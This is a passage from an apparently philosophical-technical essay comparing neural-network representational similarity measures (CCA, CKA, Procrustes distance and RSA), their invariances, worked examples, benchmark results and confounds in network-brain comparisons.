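The main early experiment was what Kornblith and colleagues called a sanity check. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design, each from a different random start, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another. A similarity measure passes if it usually matches layers at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

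They repeated the test with ten Transformers, the design behind current language models, trained to translate English into German. Each had 12 sublayers. The table gives a range because the activations came from four places within a sublayer.

| Measure | Convolutional networks (% correct) | Transformers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average ρ | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, average ρ² | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
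| SVCCA, average ρ | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, average ρ² | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA without normalization | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

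(SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, applies CCA after discarding the directions with the least variance. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the representation. Linear regression measures how much of one layer's variance a weighted sum of the other's units can predict.)

CKA appears to win decisively in the first column, and this result helped make it popular. The less well-known results in the second column count against a general conclusion, because on Transformers CCA matches layers about as well as linear CKA and sometimes better. The difference is probably due to layer width. The convolutional layers vary greatly in width, and CCA scores rise with width whether or not two layers have anything in common. The Transformer layers are all equally wide, and the comparison used 75,804 words and word fragments as inputs, so this bias could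 not favor one layer over another. If that is right, CCA failed on convolutional networks because inputs were scarce, and its failure doesn't show that invertible linear maps destroy something real.

Kornblith and colleagues report that the two kinds of sublayer in the Transformers differ in the scale of their features, and that this difference is consistent across networks. CCA cannot detect it because CCA scores are identical before and after the step that rescales each feature.

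The test also assumes that layers at the same depth correspond. This is plausible for networks of identical design, but it is an assumption about convergence, so a researcher who chooses CKA because it passes the test cannot then treat the matches as independent evidence that networks converge. The assumption is modest, though, because it only requires corresponding layers to be more alike than other pairs, not alike in any absolute sense.

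### Gradient descent and rotations

Kornblith and colleagues' deeper objection to CCA is that training is sensitive to the maps CCA ignores. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose a layer with weights W takes the activations X and produces XW. If G is the gradient and η the step size, one step changes the output by −ηXG. If we replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, the output stays the same, but the gradient becomes AᵀG and the next step changes the output by −ηXAAᵀG. In general, this matches the original change only if A is orthogonal (AAᵀ = I). If AAᵀ is a multiple of I, only the effective step size changes.

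Only this argument of theirs leads specifically to the orthogonal group. For a whole network, they add the condition that rotation leaves the distribution of the random starting weights unchanged, as it does for independent Gaussian weights. Rotating the activations then doesn't change how likely each course of training is, but stretching them does. They also cite the popularity of batch normalization, which rescales each unit by its variation across examples and would be pointless if scale made no difference to learning.

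However, the derivation depends on the learning rule. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, adjusts the step for each weight according to the past size of that weight's gradient. It squares the gradient entry by entry, and squaring before rotating gives a different result from squaring after. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent follows a rotated path when the parameters are rotated, and illustrates that Adam does not. According to Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Adam's path transforms with the parameters only when their coordinates are reordered or change sign.

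Singh tested this on Transformers that started as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, the component that determines how much each word draws on the others. The copies stayed together under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the weight products that determine attention differed by 56 percent. These rotations act inside an attention head rather than on a whole layer's activations, but the copies separate for the same reason.

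If the behavior of training determines which structure is real, the orthogonal group suits networks trained by gradient descent or by Muon, a newer optimizer that also respects rotations. Networks trained with Adam would need a much smaller group. Two networks with identical weights could then have different structures because they were trained with different optimizers. An ontic realist should find this hard to accept, since the argument was supposed to be about what is in the network now.

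### Does high variance mean importance?

The remaining argument, from Kornblith and colleagues, is that the sizes of directions are consistent across networks and useful. CCA discards this information by treating a direction with tiny variance like one with huge variance. In their networks, the large principal components were similar across random starts, and in the next-to-last layer the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes. Distances between activation vectors, which depend mainly on the large components, also work well in applications such as repainting a photograph in the style of another picture.

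Raghu and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They considered many low-variance directions "primarily noise", and SVCCA keeps only enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance. Strongly stretching a representation can change which directions are kept, so SVCCA is not fully invariant to linear maps either.

But a network may rely on a direction with little variance. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97 percent of the components before CKA showed a larger change than the difference between two models with different random starts. By that point, the accuracy of a simple classifier that judged the sentiment of sentences from the remaining activations had dropped from 80 to 63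 percent, where guessing gives 50. Projection-weighted CCA reached the same threshold after they deleted about 55 percent of the components, but it was too sensitive to random starts. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random start as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

An added classifier may show only what information is present, not what BERT uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) address this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* with a network whose task they designed. The network received 32 binary inputs and had to output two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in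 *Representation biases* that, in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent.

In the 2024 experiments, adding a suitable vector along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the easy one unchanged, unless the vector was extremely large. The low-variance direction therefore had a causal effect on the network's answers, and a smaller change along it was enough to flip them. Part of the difference in variance came from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The variance also depended on architecture. Color, the easiest feature, accounted for most of it in some image networks, while shape accounted for more than color in networks with shortcut connections between layers.

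CKA exaggerates differences in variance between components. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that the score depends on the square of a component's variance when that component alone changes. Suppose two networks each represent the same easy feature with a variance of 10 and a hard feature with a variance of 1, but the two hard features are unrelated. Their CKA is 10² / (10² + 1²), or about 0.99, although they share only one of their two features. Their average squared canonical correlation is 0.5, which reflects this overlap more accurately in this case.

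This is strong evidence against treating variance as a general sign of importance, but it does not justify using CCA, which would give a direction of pure noise the same weight as the hard feature. Kornblith and colleagues called the measurement of similarity "an ill-defined problem" and left open whether other kernels or weightings would be better. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) offer a different justification for both measures. Suppose we find the weighted sum of activations that best recovers each of various quantities. CKA and CCA can both be understood as the average agreement between these best readouts from two networks. On this account, the choice between them depends on which readouts we care about and need not rest on geometry alone. That is an improvement if we want to know what can be read out of a representation. But the next layer of a network performs particular readouts,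 and an average over many possible ones may give those very little weight.

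## How Procrustes distance and CKA disagree while sharing an invariance group

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a representation changes neither its linear CKA nor its normalized Procrustes distance to another representation. Both measures treat the same representations as identical, but they can rank pairs of differing representations differently by similarity.

### Rotating one representation onto another

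The Procrustes distance between X and Y is the mismatch that remains after we rotate or reflect Y to fit X as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q ranges over the orthogonal maps. If one layer has fewer units than the other, we add columns of zeros. (The name is misleading, since the Procrustes of Greek myth stretched his guests to fit a bed and this method only turns them.)

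The best rotation has a closed-form solution, which Peter Schönemann published in 1966. The squared mismatch is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the trace depends on Q, so the best Q is the one that maximizes it. The matrix XᵀY, called the cross-covariance, factors into USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(SZ), where Z = VᵀQU is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so tr(SZ) is at most the sum of the σᵢ. It reaches that maximum when Z is the identity matrix, which gives Q = VUᵀ.

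Subtracting each column's average and dividing each matrix by its norm removes position and size. The only quantity left is

P = Σ σᵢ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖),

which we can call the Procrustes cosine. It runs from 0 to 1, and the normalized distance is √(2 − 2P). CKA uses the same singular values but squares them:

CKA = Σ σᵢ² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The example with four photographs shows this effect. For network A and its copy with unit 1 halved, the singular values are 8 and 9, so P = 17 / (5 · √13), or about 0.94. For A and B, the network that places all photographs equally far apart, P is about 0.81. The CKA values for these pairs are almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.79, whereas the Procrustes similarity is clearly higher for A and its copy.

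### Why a true metric is useful

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) aims to compare thousands of networks at once, for example by clustering them. Many clustering methods assume a metric, which is a distance that is zero only between equivalent representations, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality says that the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Without it, two networks can both be close to a third and still be far from each other.

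Simple dissimilarity scores often violate the triangle inequality. Suppose the angle between two representations is the arccosine of P, and that X and Z are 10 degrees apart, Z and Y are 10 degrees apart, and X and Y are 20 degrees apart. If we use 1 − P as the distance, the two shorter distances are 0.015 each and the longer one is 0.060, about twice their sum. The angle itself satisfies the inequality.

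Williams and colleagues found violations of the triangle inequality in real data. They compared the responses of 48 mouse brain regions to a film, which gave 1,128 pairs. With 1 − P as the distance, 17 pairs violated the inequality, and 14 did so under a standard version of RSA. Violations were far more common in the first layers of 2,000 image networks, affecting 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs. The violations also changed the results of later analysis, since clustering the brain regions with 1 − P and with the angle gave trees only about 85 percent similar.

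Williams and colleagues start from any metric and any group of maps that preserve it, and define a new distance as the smallest one that any map in the group can achieve between two representations. This new distance is also a metric. It satisfies the triangle inequality because aligning Y with Z and then Z with X amounts to applying a single map from the group, and the best direct alignment of Y with X is at least as good. Among linear maps, only orthogonal ones preserve Euclidean distance, so the construction covers permutations and rotations directly. To cover all invertible linear maps, Williams and colleagues first rescale every representation so that it varies equally in all directions, and then rotate. This yields a metric version of CCA, and partial rescaling gives a continuous range of metrics between CCA and Procrustes.

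These are good reasons to want a metric, but they do not favor Procrustes over CKA, because the arccosine of CKA is also a metric, as Williams and colleagues point out.

### One shared direction and forty that differ

CKA equals 1 only if the two centered Gram matrices are proportional. The Procrustes cosine equals 1 only if a rotation and a uniform rescaling carry one centered representation onto the other. These conditions are equivalent, so both measures equal 1 for the same pairs of representations. Both are also computed from the same information, because the σᵢ² are the nonzero eigenvalues of the product of the two Gram matrices.

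To see how they can still diverge, suppose that two centered Gram matrices share one direction with eigenvalue 100. An eigenvalue here is the amount of variation along a direction. Each matrix also has 20 further directions with eigenvalue 1 that the other lacks. The cross-covariance then has a single nonzero singular value, √100 · √100 = 100. The squared norm of each Gram matrix is 100² + 20 · 1² = 10,020, and the squared norm of each representation is 100 + 20 = 120. Therefore

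CKA = 10,000 / 10,020 ≈ 0.998 and P = 100 / 120 ≈ 0.83.

CCA, which ignores variance, would give an average squared correlation of 1/21, or about 0.05.

A third representation, Z, of the same inputs has all 21 directions of X. Its eigenvalue is 1 in each of the 20 small directions and 16 in the large one, where X has 100.

| Compared with X | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Y, which shares only the large direction | 0.998 | 0.83 |
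| Z, which shares every direction but varies less along the large one | 0.974 | 0.91 |

CKA puts Y closer to X, while Procrustes puts Z closer. They disagree because CKA squares the variances, so 20 small disagreements barely offset one large agreement. Procrustes adds the variances without squaring them, so the small disagreements count for more.

The gap grows when the unshared variation is spread more thinly:

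| Unshared directions in each representation | Eigenvalue of each | CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |

In the last row, half of the variation in each representation has no counterpart in the other, yet CKA is almost perfect.

### Exact and approximate sameness

An invariance group determines which representations count as the same, but not how far apart different ones are. Klein's programme therefore lets a realist define identical structure but not nearly identical structure. Philosophers could overlook this in Worrall's favorite example, because Fresnel's equations for light survived intact in Maxwell's theory. Networks trained from different random starts practically never have Gram matrices that match exactly, so any claim that they share a structure is a claim that their structures are approximately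 the same. A realist who makes this claim has to choose a measure of closeness as well as a group, and defend that choice separately.

For a fixed set of inputs, the choice between the two measures matters less as representations become nearly identical. Both scores vary continuously and reach 1 for the same pairs, so the Procrustes cosine must approach 1 as CKA does. But this guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows. The last row of the table shows that even a CKA of 0.9999 is compatible with a cosine of 0.5.

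In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure makes little difference for minimal networks that solve sufficiently hard tasks. Their exact theorems show that if a linear map matches two such networks perfectly in one or more layers, their individual units match as well. They acknowledge that a perfect match almost never happens in practice, so they also prove approximate versions. Their result gives realists some hope that the measures will agree for very capable networks, but it cannot settle a dispute over two networks whose CKA is 0.8.

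Two representations can also have a CKA close to zero when they agree exactly under a looser standard, the ranking of all pairs of inputs by distance. *From Plato to Aristotle (2026)* proves that this can happen if the inputs vary along few effective directions relative to their number.

### Testing the measures against behavior

The networks' behavior may determine the right notion of closeness if geometry cannot. Ding and colleagues proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They collected sets of representations that differed in layer, random start or number of deleted components, and took the most accurate one in each set as a reference. They then calculated how far every other representation was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed. A good measure's distances should rank the representations in roughly the same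 order as the accuracy gaps.

The table gives the rank correlations for five of their six tests on language models, and the average of all six. The first two rows use the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations. The others use the whole model's accuracy on unusual sentence pairs.

| What differs | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
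| Deleted components and random start | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both random starts | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both random starts | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average of six tests | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Procrustes came first in only one of the six tests and second in the other five, but it has the best average because it never came last. On image models, it was nearly level with CKA, scoring 0.30 against CKA's 0.31.

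Procrustes is again intermediate in the deletion test. The Procrustes distance exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starts once about 85 percent of the components were deleted, while the CKA distance did so only at 97 percent. With 85 percent deleted, the sentiment classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 70 percent. Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's insensitivity to its squaring of variances.

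This is reasonable evidence for preferring Procrustes when small components matter, but it does not show which measure of closeness is correct. The averages differ only slightly, and all three measures did badly on the last two language tests. The standard is also rather crude, because two models that make the same number of mistakes on entirely different sentences have no accuracy gap, so a measure that detects the difference between them scores lower for it.

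A larger benchmark tries to correct this by using several standards. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, assembled 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, texts and images. Two of their six tests compare representational similarity with behavior, one using differences in accuracy and the other using differences in individual predictions. The remaining tests depend on how the researchers built or trained the models:

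- Models trained on correct labels should differ from models trained on partly or wholly random ones.
- Models that learned to rely on an artificial clue planted in the data should differ from models that could not rely on it.
- Models trained with different amounts of artificial variation in the inputs should differ from one another.
- Within one network, neighboring layers should be more alike than distant layers.

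The benchmark paper states that representational similarity has no general ground truth, and its tests support this. Two models might reach the same accuracy, one by using the planted clue and the other by using the real content of the images. A measure would then score well on the accuracy test by rating them similar, and on the planted-clue test by rating them different. Both tests are sensible, but they address different questions. A measure's benchmark scores can therefore help a researcher who has a particular question, but averaging the six scores cannot give a realist the one true degree of resemblance.

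### Changing the score while the network does the same thing

Behavioral tests ask whether a measure notices important changes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the opposite failure, in which CKA changes although the network does much the same as before. They took a representation, left a subset S of its points in place and moved all the others a distance c in one direction. If S contains a share ρ of the points, then as c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

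ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √R.

Here R is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It estimates how many dimensions a representation effectively uses.

As we move the two vehicles in network A further from the animals along unit 1, CKA with the original falls from 1 toward 0.87. If the next layer depends only on whether unit 1 is above 3, its output for every photograph stays the same. CKA can fall much further with larger samples. Davari and colleagues took a small image network's activations for 10,000 photographs and moved a group of them without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped almost to zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving a single photograph far enough had a similar effect.

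They then trained the network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They could make all layers look alike or all look different, and even make the table of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot. Accuracy was originally 85.9 percent and stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent in all these versions. When they made all layers look alike, the training had moved some points of one class far away from the rest, much as in their theorem.

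The retraining experiment is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because it changed the weights, and a network can reach the same accuracy through different internal computations. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem. If the next layer's weights map the direction of movement to zero, the movement has no effect on anything downstream.

Davari and colleagues suggest using Procrustes alongside CKA, but it has the same weakness. In the vehicles example, the Procrustes cosine falls to 0.80, lower than CKA. If one of 10,000 typical points moves very far away, the cosine falls to about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Moving only some of the points is not a rotation of the whole space, so it falls outside the invariance group that the two measures share and changes both, whether or not the network uses the difference.

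*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks (2025)* adds random noise to a copy of a representation that occupies k dimensions over n inputs. As the noise grows, CKA between the copy and the original falls to at most about √(k/n), which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. The same calculation gives the same limit for the Procrustes cosine. But when the noise is weak and spread over many dimensions, CKA hardly changes while the Procrustes cosine falls noticeably, as in the worked example. CKA's tolerance of small components is an advantage if they are noise, but a defect if the network uses them.

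Davari and colleagues say that they do not intend to discredit CKA, and that some of their transformations may be rare in practice. That seems fair for networks trained in a standard way by the same researchers. It is less reassuring for a philosophical claim about which structure explains a network's function, since a quantity that can vary freely while the function stays fixed is a poor candidate.

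### What a close match implies about readouts

We can interpret the scores more directly by asking what can be read out of the two representations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA both give the average agreement between the best readouts, and differ only in how they penalize the weights w of a readout Xw. The average is over targets, each a list with one number per input, whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Penalizing large weights gives linear CKA after normalization, while penalizing the activity of the readout gives CCA's average squared correlation. Variance matters to CKA because reading out a direction with little variance takes large weights, which the penalty discourages.

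In the worked example, the average agreement is 0.998, but for some targets the readouts from X and Y do not agree at all. If the target varies only along one of the 20 small directions that only X has, the best readout from X recovers it up to scale, while the best readout from Y is zero for every input. Harvey and colleagues also define the best and worst agreement over all targets, which would reveal such cases.

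The Procrustes distance is a proven upper bound on the average distance between readouts, so two representations that are close under Procrustes support similar readouts. Similar readouts guarantee closeness under Procrustes only when the representations have a low participation ratio. Even then the guarantee can be loose. In the worked example, the participation ratio is just 1.4, yet the Procrustes cosine is only 0.83. Procrustes is thus the stricter standard, and a realist who wants closeness to imply that the same information is available has some reason to prefer it. That reason assumes that a linear readout with this kind of penalty is the relevant way to use a representation.

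Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the dependence on a reader explicit by defining the usable information in a representation as the amount by which it improves the best prediction available to a restricted family of predictors. They conclude from experiments that CKA, RSA and Procrustes all estimate usable information under particular restrictions, and argue that two representations can look different to a rigid observer and identical to a more flexible one. For example, an observer who may only rotate and rescale cannot exactly recover A from its copy with unit 1 halved, but an observer who may use any linear map can. On this view, choosing a group means choosing which transformations the observer may use. This helps less in deciding between Procrustes and CKA, which allow the same rotations and rescalings but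 weigh the remaining errors differently.

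## Representational similarity analysis under different distance functions and inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lets the researcher choose the distance function for comparing two inputs within a network, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance each fix how to make that comparison. RSA's invariances therefore depend on the function chosen. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced RSA in 2008 to compare systems with no common units, such as brain scans, recordings from single cells and computer models.

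### From activations to a score

An analysis has four steps:

1. Choose N inputs and record the activation vector that each one produces in both systems.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between every two activation vectors. The resulting N × N table is the representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Keep only the N(N − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, since the table is symmetric and has zeros on the diagonal.
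4. Correlate the two lists of entries. Researchers usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its place in the order from smallest to largest.

In network A from the earlier examples, the six distances between the four photographs are 3, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 3, in the order cat–dog, cat–car, cat–truck, dog–car, dog–truck, car–truck. The table compares them with the distances in other networks.

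| Compared with A | RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A, with unit 1 multiplied by 1.5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| A, with unit 1 halved | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B, where all photographs are equally far apart | undefined | 0.79 |
| C, where dog and truck have changed places | −1 | 0.24 |

The first network gets a perfect score because its distances keep their order, as in the earlier example. C gets the lowest possible score because the closest pairs in A are the farthest apart in C. B gets no score because its distances are all tied, so there is no order to correlate.

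### What each distance function ignores

Take three activation vectors, a = (1, 0), b = (3, 0) and c = (1, 1). The Euclidean distance from a is 2 to b and 1 to c, so c is nearer. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine distance from a is 0 to b, which points in the same direction, and 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, to c, so b is nearer.

Euclidean and cosine distance differ only in that Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the activation vectors. If we first rescale every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both rank all pairs in the same order. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether the overall strength of a response is part of the representation's structure.

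Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors across units. It equals the cosine distance between the vectors after we subtract each vector's mean across units. CKA instead subtracts each unit's mean across inputs. In *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, Kieval (2022) reports that researchers commonly choose correlation distance because it ignores scale, but considers it an open question whether this is a principled reason.

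Rotations can change correlation distance. For example, subtracting the mean of 1/3 from the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). Their inner product is −1/3 and each has a squared length of 2/3, so the correlation is −0.5 and the distance is 1.5. An orthogonal map can take the original vectors to (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The entries of the new second vector sum to zero, so subtracting the means leaves the inner product at 0. The correlation is then 0 and the distance is 1. The map leaves the Euclidean distance at √2 and the cosine distance at 1.

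Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, also notes that correlation distance is not invariant to rotation, but attributes this to a change in the angle between the vectors. A rotation about the origin preserves angles, but it can change how much of each vector lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and correlation distance removes that component by subtracting each vector's average. Correlation distance is therefore invariant only under orthogonal maps that keep this direction in place or reverse it. The orthogonal maps that keep it in place are also the ones that leave the function of a network with LayerNorm unchanged. In a network with RMSNorm, every rotation can leave the function unchanged, so correlation distance depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

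Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along directions in which the activations vary a lot. If x and y are two rows of X and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

d² = (x − y) Σ⁻¹ (x − y)ᵀ.

Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear map A, because the map turns x − y into (x − y)A and Σ into AᵀΣA, and the factors of A cancel. In network A, the units have variances of 4 and 2.25, and Mahalanobis distance turns the rectangle into a square with sides of 2, which makes the cat as close to the car as to the dog. This invariance has the same drawback as it had for CCA. If a layer has one unit fewer than there are inputs and the activations vary in as many dimensions as they can, every pair of inputs is equally far apart. Neuroscientists usually avoid this by estimating Σ from noise, meaning the variation in a brain's responses when the same stimulus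 is repeated. A network without randomness responds identically each time, so it has no such noise.

| Distance function | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | Orthogonal maps; adding the same vector to every activation vector |
| Cosine | Orthogonal maps; multiplying any activation vector by its own positive factor |
| Correlation | Orthogonal maps that keep or reverse the direction (1, 1, …, 1); multiplying any activation vector by its own positive factor; adding the same number to every unit for any one input |
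| Mahalanobis, with Σ from the same activations | Invertible linear maps; adding the same vector to every activation vector |

Rank correlation then ignores any further change that preserves the order of the distances, such as squaring them all.

The choice of distance function can decide a scientific question. Grujičić discusses a 2014 experiment in which Ramírez and colleagues scanned the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, while people looked at faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view, and another was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. Correlation distance favored the single-view hypothesis, but Euclidean distance did not distinguish between them. Unlike Euclidean distance, correlation distance discards the region's average activity, so which result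 to believe depends on whether later brain areas use that average, which the distance tables cannot show.

### Keeping only the order

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) offers ordinal measures for comparing representations, which use only the order of distances. A simple example is to check, for each triple of inputs, whether the first is closer to the second or to the third, and count how often two networks agree. Four photographs give 12 such comparisons. Network A agrees with its copy on all 12 after we multiply unit 1 by 1.5, and on 8 after we halve unit 1. It agrees with C on none. A score of 8 out of 12 is the fraction of comparisons on which the networks agree, while a CKA of 0.80 has no such plain meaning. But the number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of inputs and reaches almost 500 million for 1,000 inputs, so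 computing time is a concern.

For four points, the order of the distances between them is a much weaker structure than the distances themselves, but it becomes far more restrictive as points are added. In 2014, Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg proved that as points fill a connected region of a space more densely, the complete order of their distances fixes their arrangement more closely, up to rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling. When the points are dense enough, a realist who accepts only the order of distances is therefore committed to nearly the same structure as one who accepts their proportions. But the theorem concerns the limit of many points, and real samples rarely fill a space with hundreds of dimensions.

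Ordinal measures also have a weakness, because ranking gives a negligible difference as much weight as a large one. Khaous and Wisniewski found that some networks, including untrained ones, produced activation vectors pointing in almost the same direction, with cosine distances of around one millionth, so rounding errors determined the order of the smallest distances. Recalculating the distances with more digits raised one RSA score from 0.794 to 0.891.

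### Similar distances from different features

A high RSA score does not show that two systems respond to the same things, even with a suitable distance function. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in four studies in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

Dujmović and colleagues began with two artificial systems, one that compared points by a function of Euclidean distance and one that used the cosine of the angle between them. For 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1), the systems' tables of pairwise comparisons were highly correlated, because the clusters are far apart and also lie in different directions from the origin. The correlation was low for clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction. The researchers call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and its dependence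 on the data a modulation effect.

Next they trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One copy was trained on the ordinary photographs, and others on photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the class. For one of these, they arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation of over 0.9 with the distances between classes in the ordinary network. This copy classified perfectly when the pixel was present and was near chance when it was missing, so it had learned little else about the photographs. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Copies trained with other pixel arrangements scored much lower. On images without the pixel, all the scores were low.

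The remaining studies compared networks with brains:

- **Monkeys.** The brain data came from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a late stage of visual processing, and covered 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers added a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and matched its positions to the distances between categories in the monkeys' responses. A network that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did (p = 0.384 for the difference).
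- **Humans.** For 92 images in six categories, the researchers placed the pixels by hand without using any brain data. They put the positions for animate things near one another and those for faces closer to each other than to bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels again matched human brain activity as well as ordinary networks did (p = 0.647). Random positions gave significantly lower scores.

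The p-values come from *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the same work. They do not prove that the scores were equal, but the argument only requires the pixel-reading networks to score high. The human study is more worrying because the positions only had to follow an ordinary hierarchy of categories, whereas in the monkey study the researchers fitted the patch to the table it had to match. Many features of natural images probably follow such a hierarchy too. For example, dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble airplanes in shape, texture and color.

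These studies show that such confounds can produce high scores, but not that they explain any published result. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this, although they argue in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024) that the image sets now in use probably contain such confounds. Related evidence comes from a different method, which predicts brain activity from a network's activations. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on the same macaque data to find out which visual features drive these predictions. They concluded that predicting the activity well is not a good measure of how closely a network matches this part of the brain. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), earlier work by Conwell and colleagues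 found that very different architectures can match brains about equally well, and that the variety of images a network had learned from was the most consistent influence on its score.

### Was RSA meant to reveal mechanism?

The dispute is older than RSA. In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the brain represents a thing by a position in the space of its neurons' activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that this gives no way to compare two people, since no two brains have the same neurons. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered with a method for comparing relative positions within each system, and RSA grew out of it. Churchland thought this met the objection. Fodor and Lepore disagreed, arguing that one person might place dogs at "small" on a scale of size and "medium" on a scale of speed, while another places them at "small" on usefulness and "medium" on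 furriness. The positions would match even though the two people think of dogs quite differently. This resembles Newman's objection, because knowing a pattern of relations is not enough to know what the relations are.

Grujičić uses this point to argue that RSA does not determine a system's mechanism, meaning the organized parts and activities that produce an ability such as recognizing objects. First, neurons with different response patterns can produce the same distances. Second, systems can produce the same distances while tracking different properties of the world. In Grujičić's example, people recognize objects mainly by shape and some image networks mainly by texture, yet networks of this kind had scored about as well as others in comparisons with human brains. Third, different distance functions emphasize different aspects of activity, and most researchers choose one without checking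 which aspects the system uses to recognize objects.

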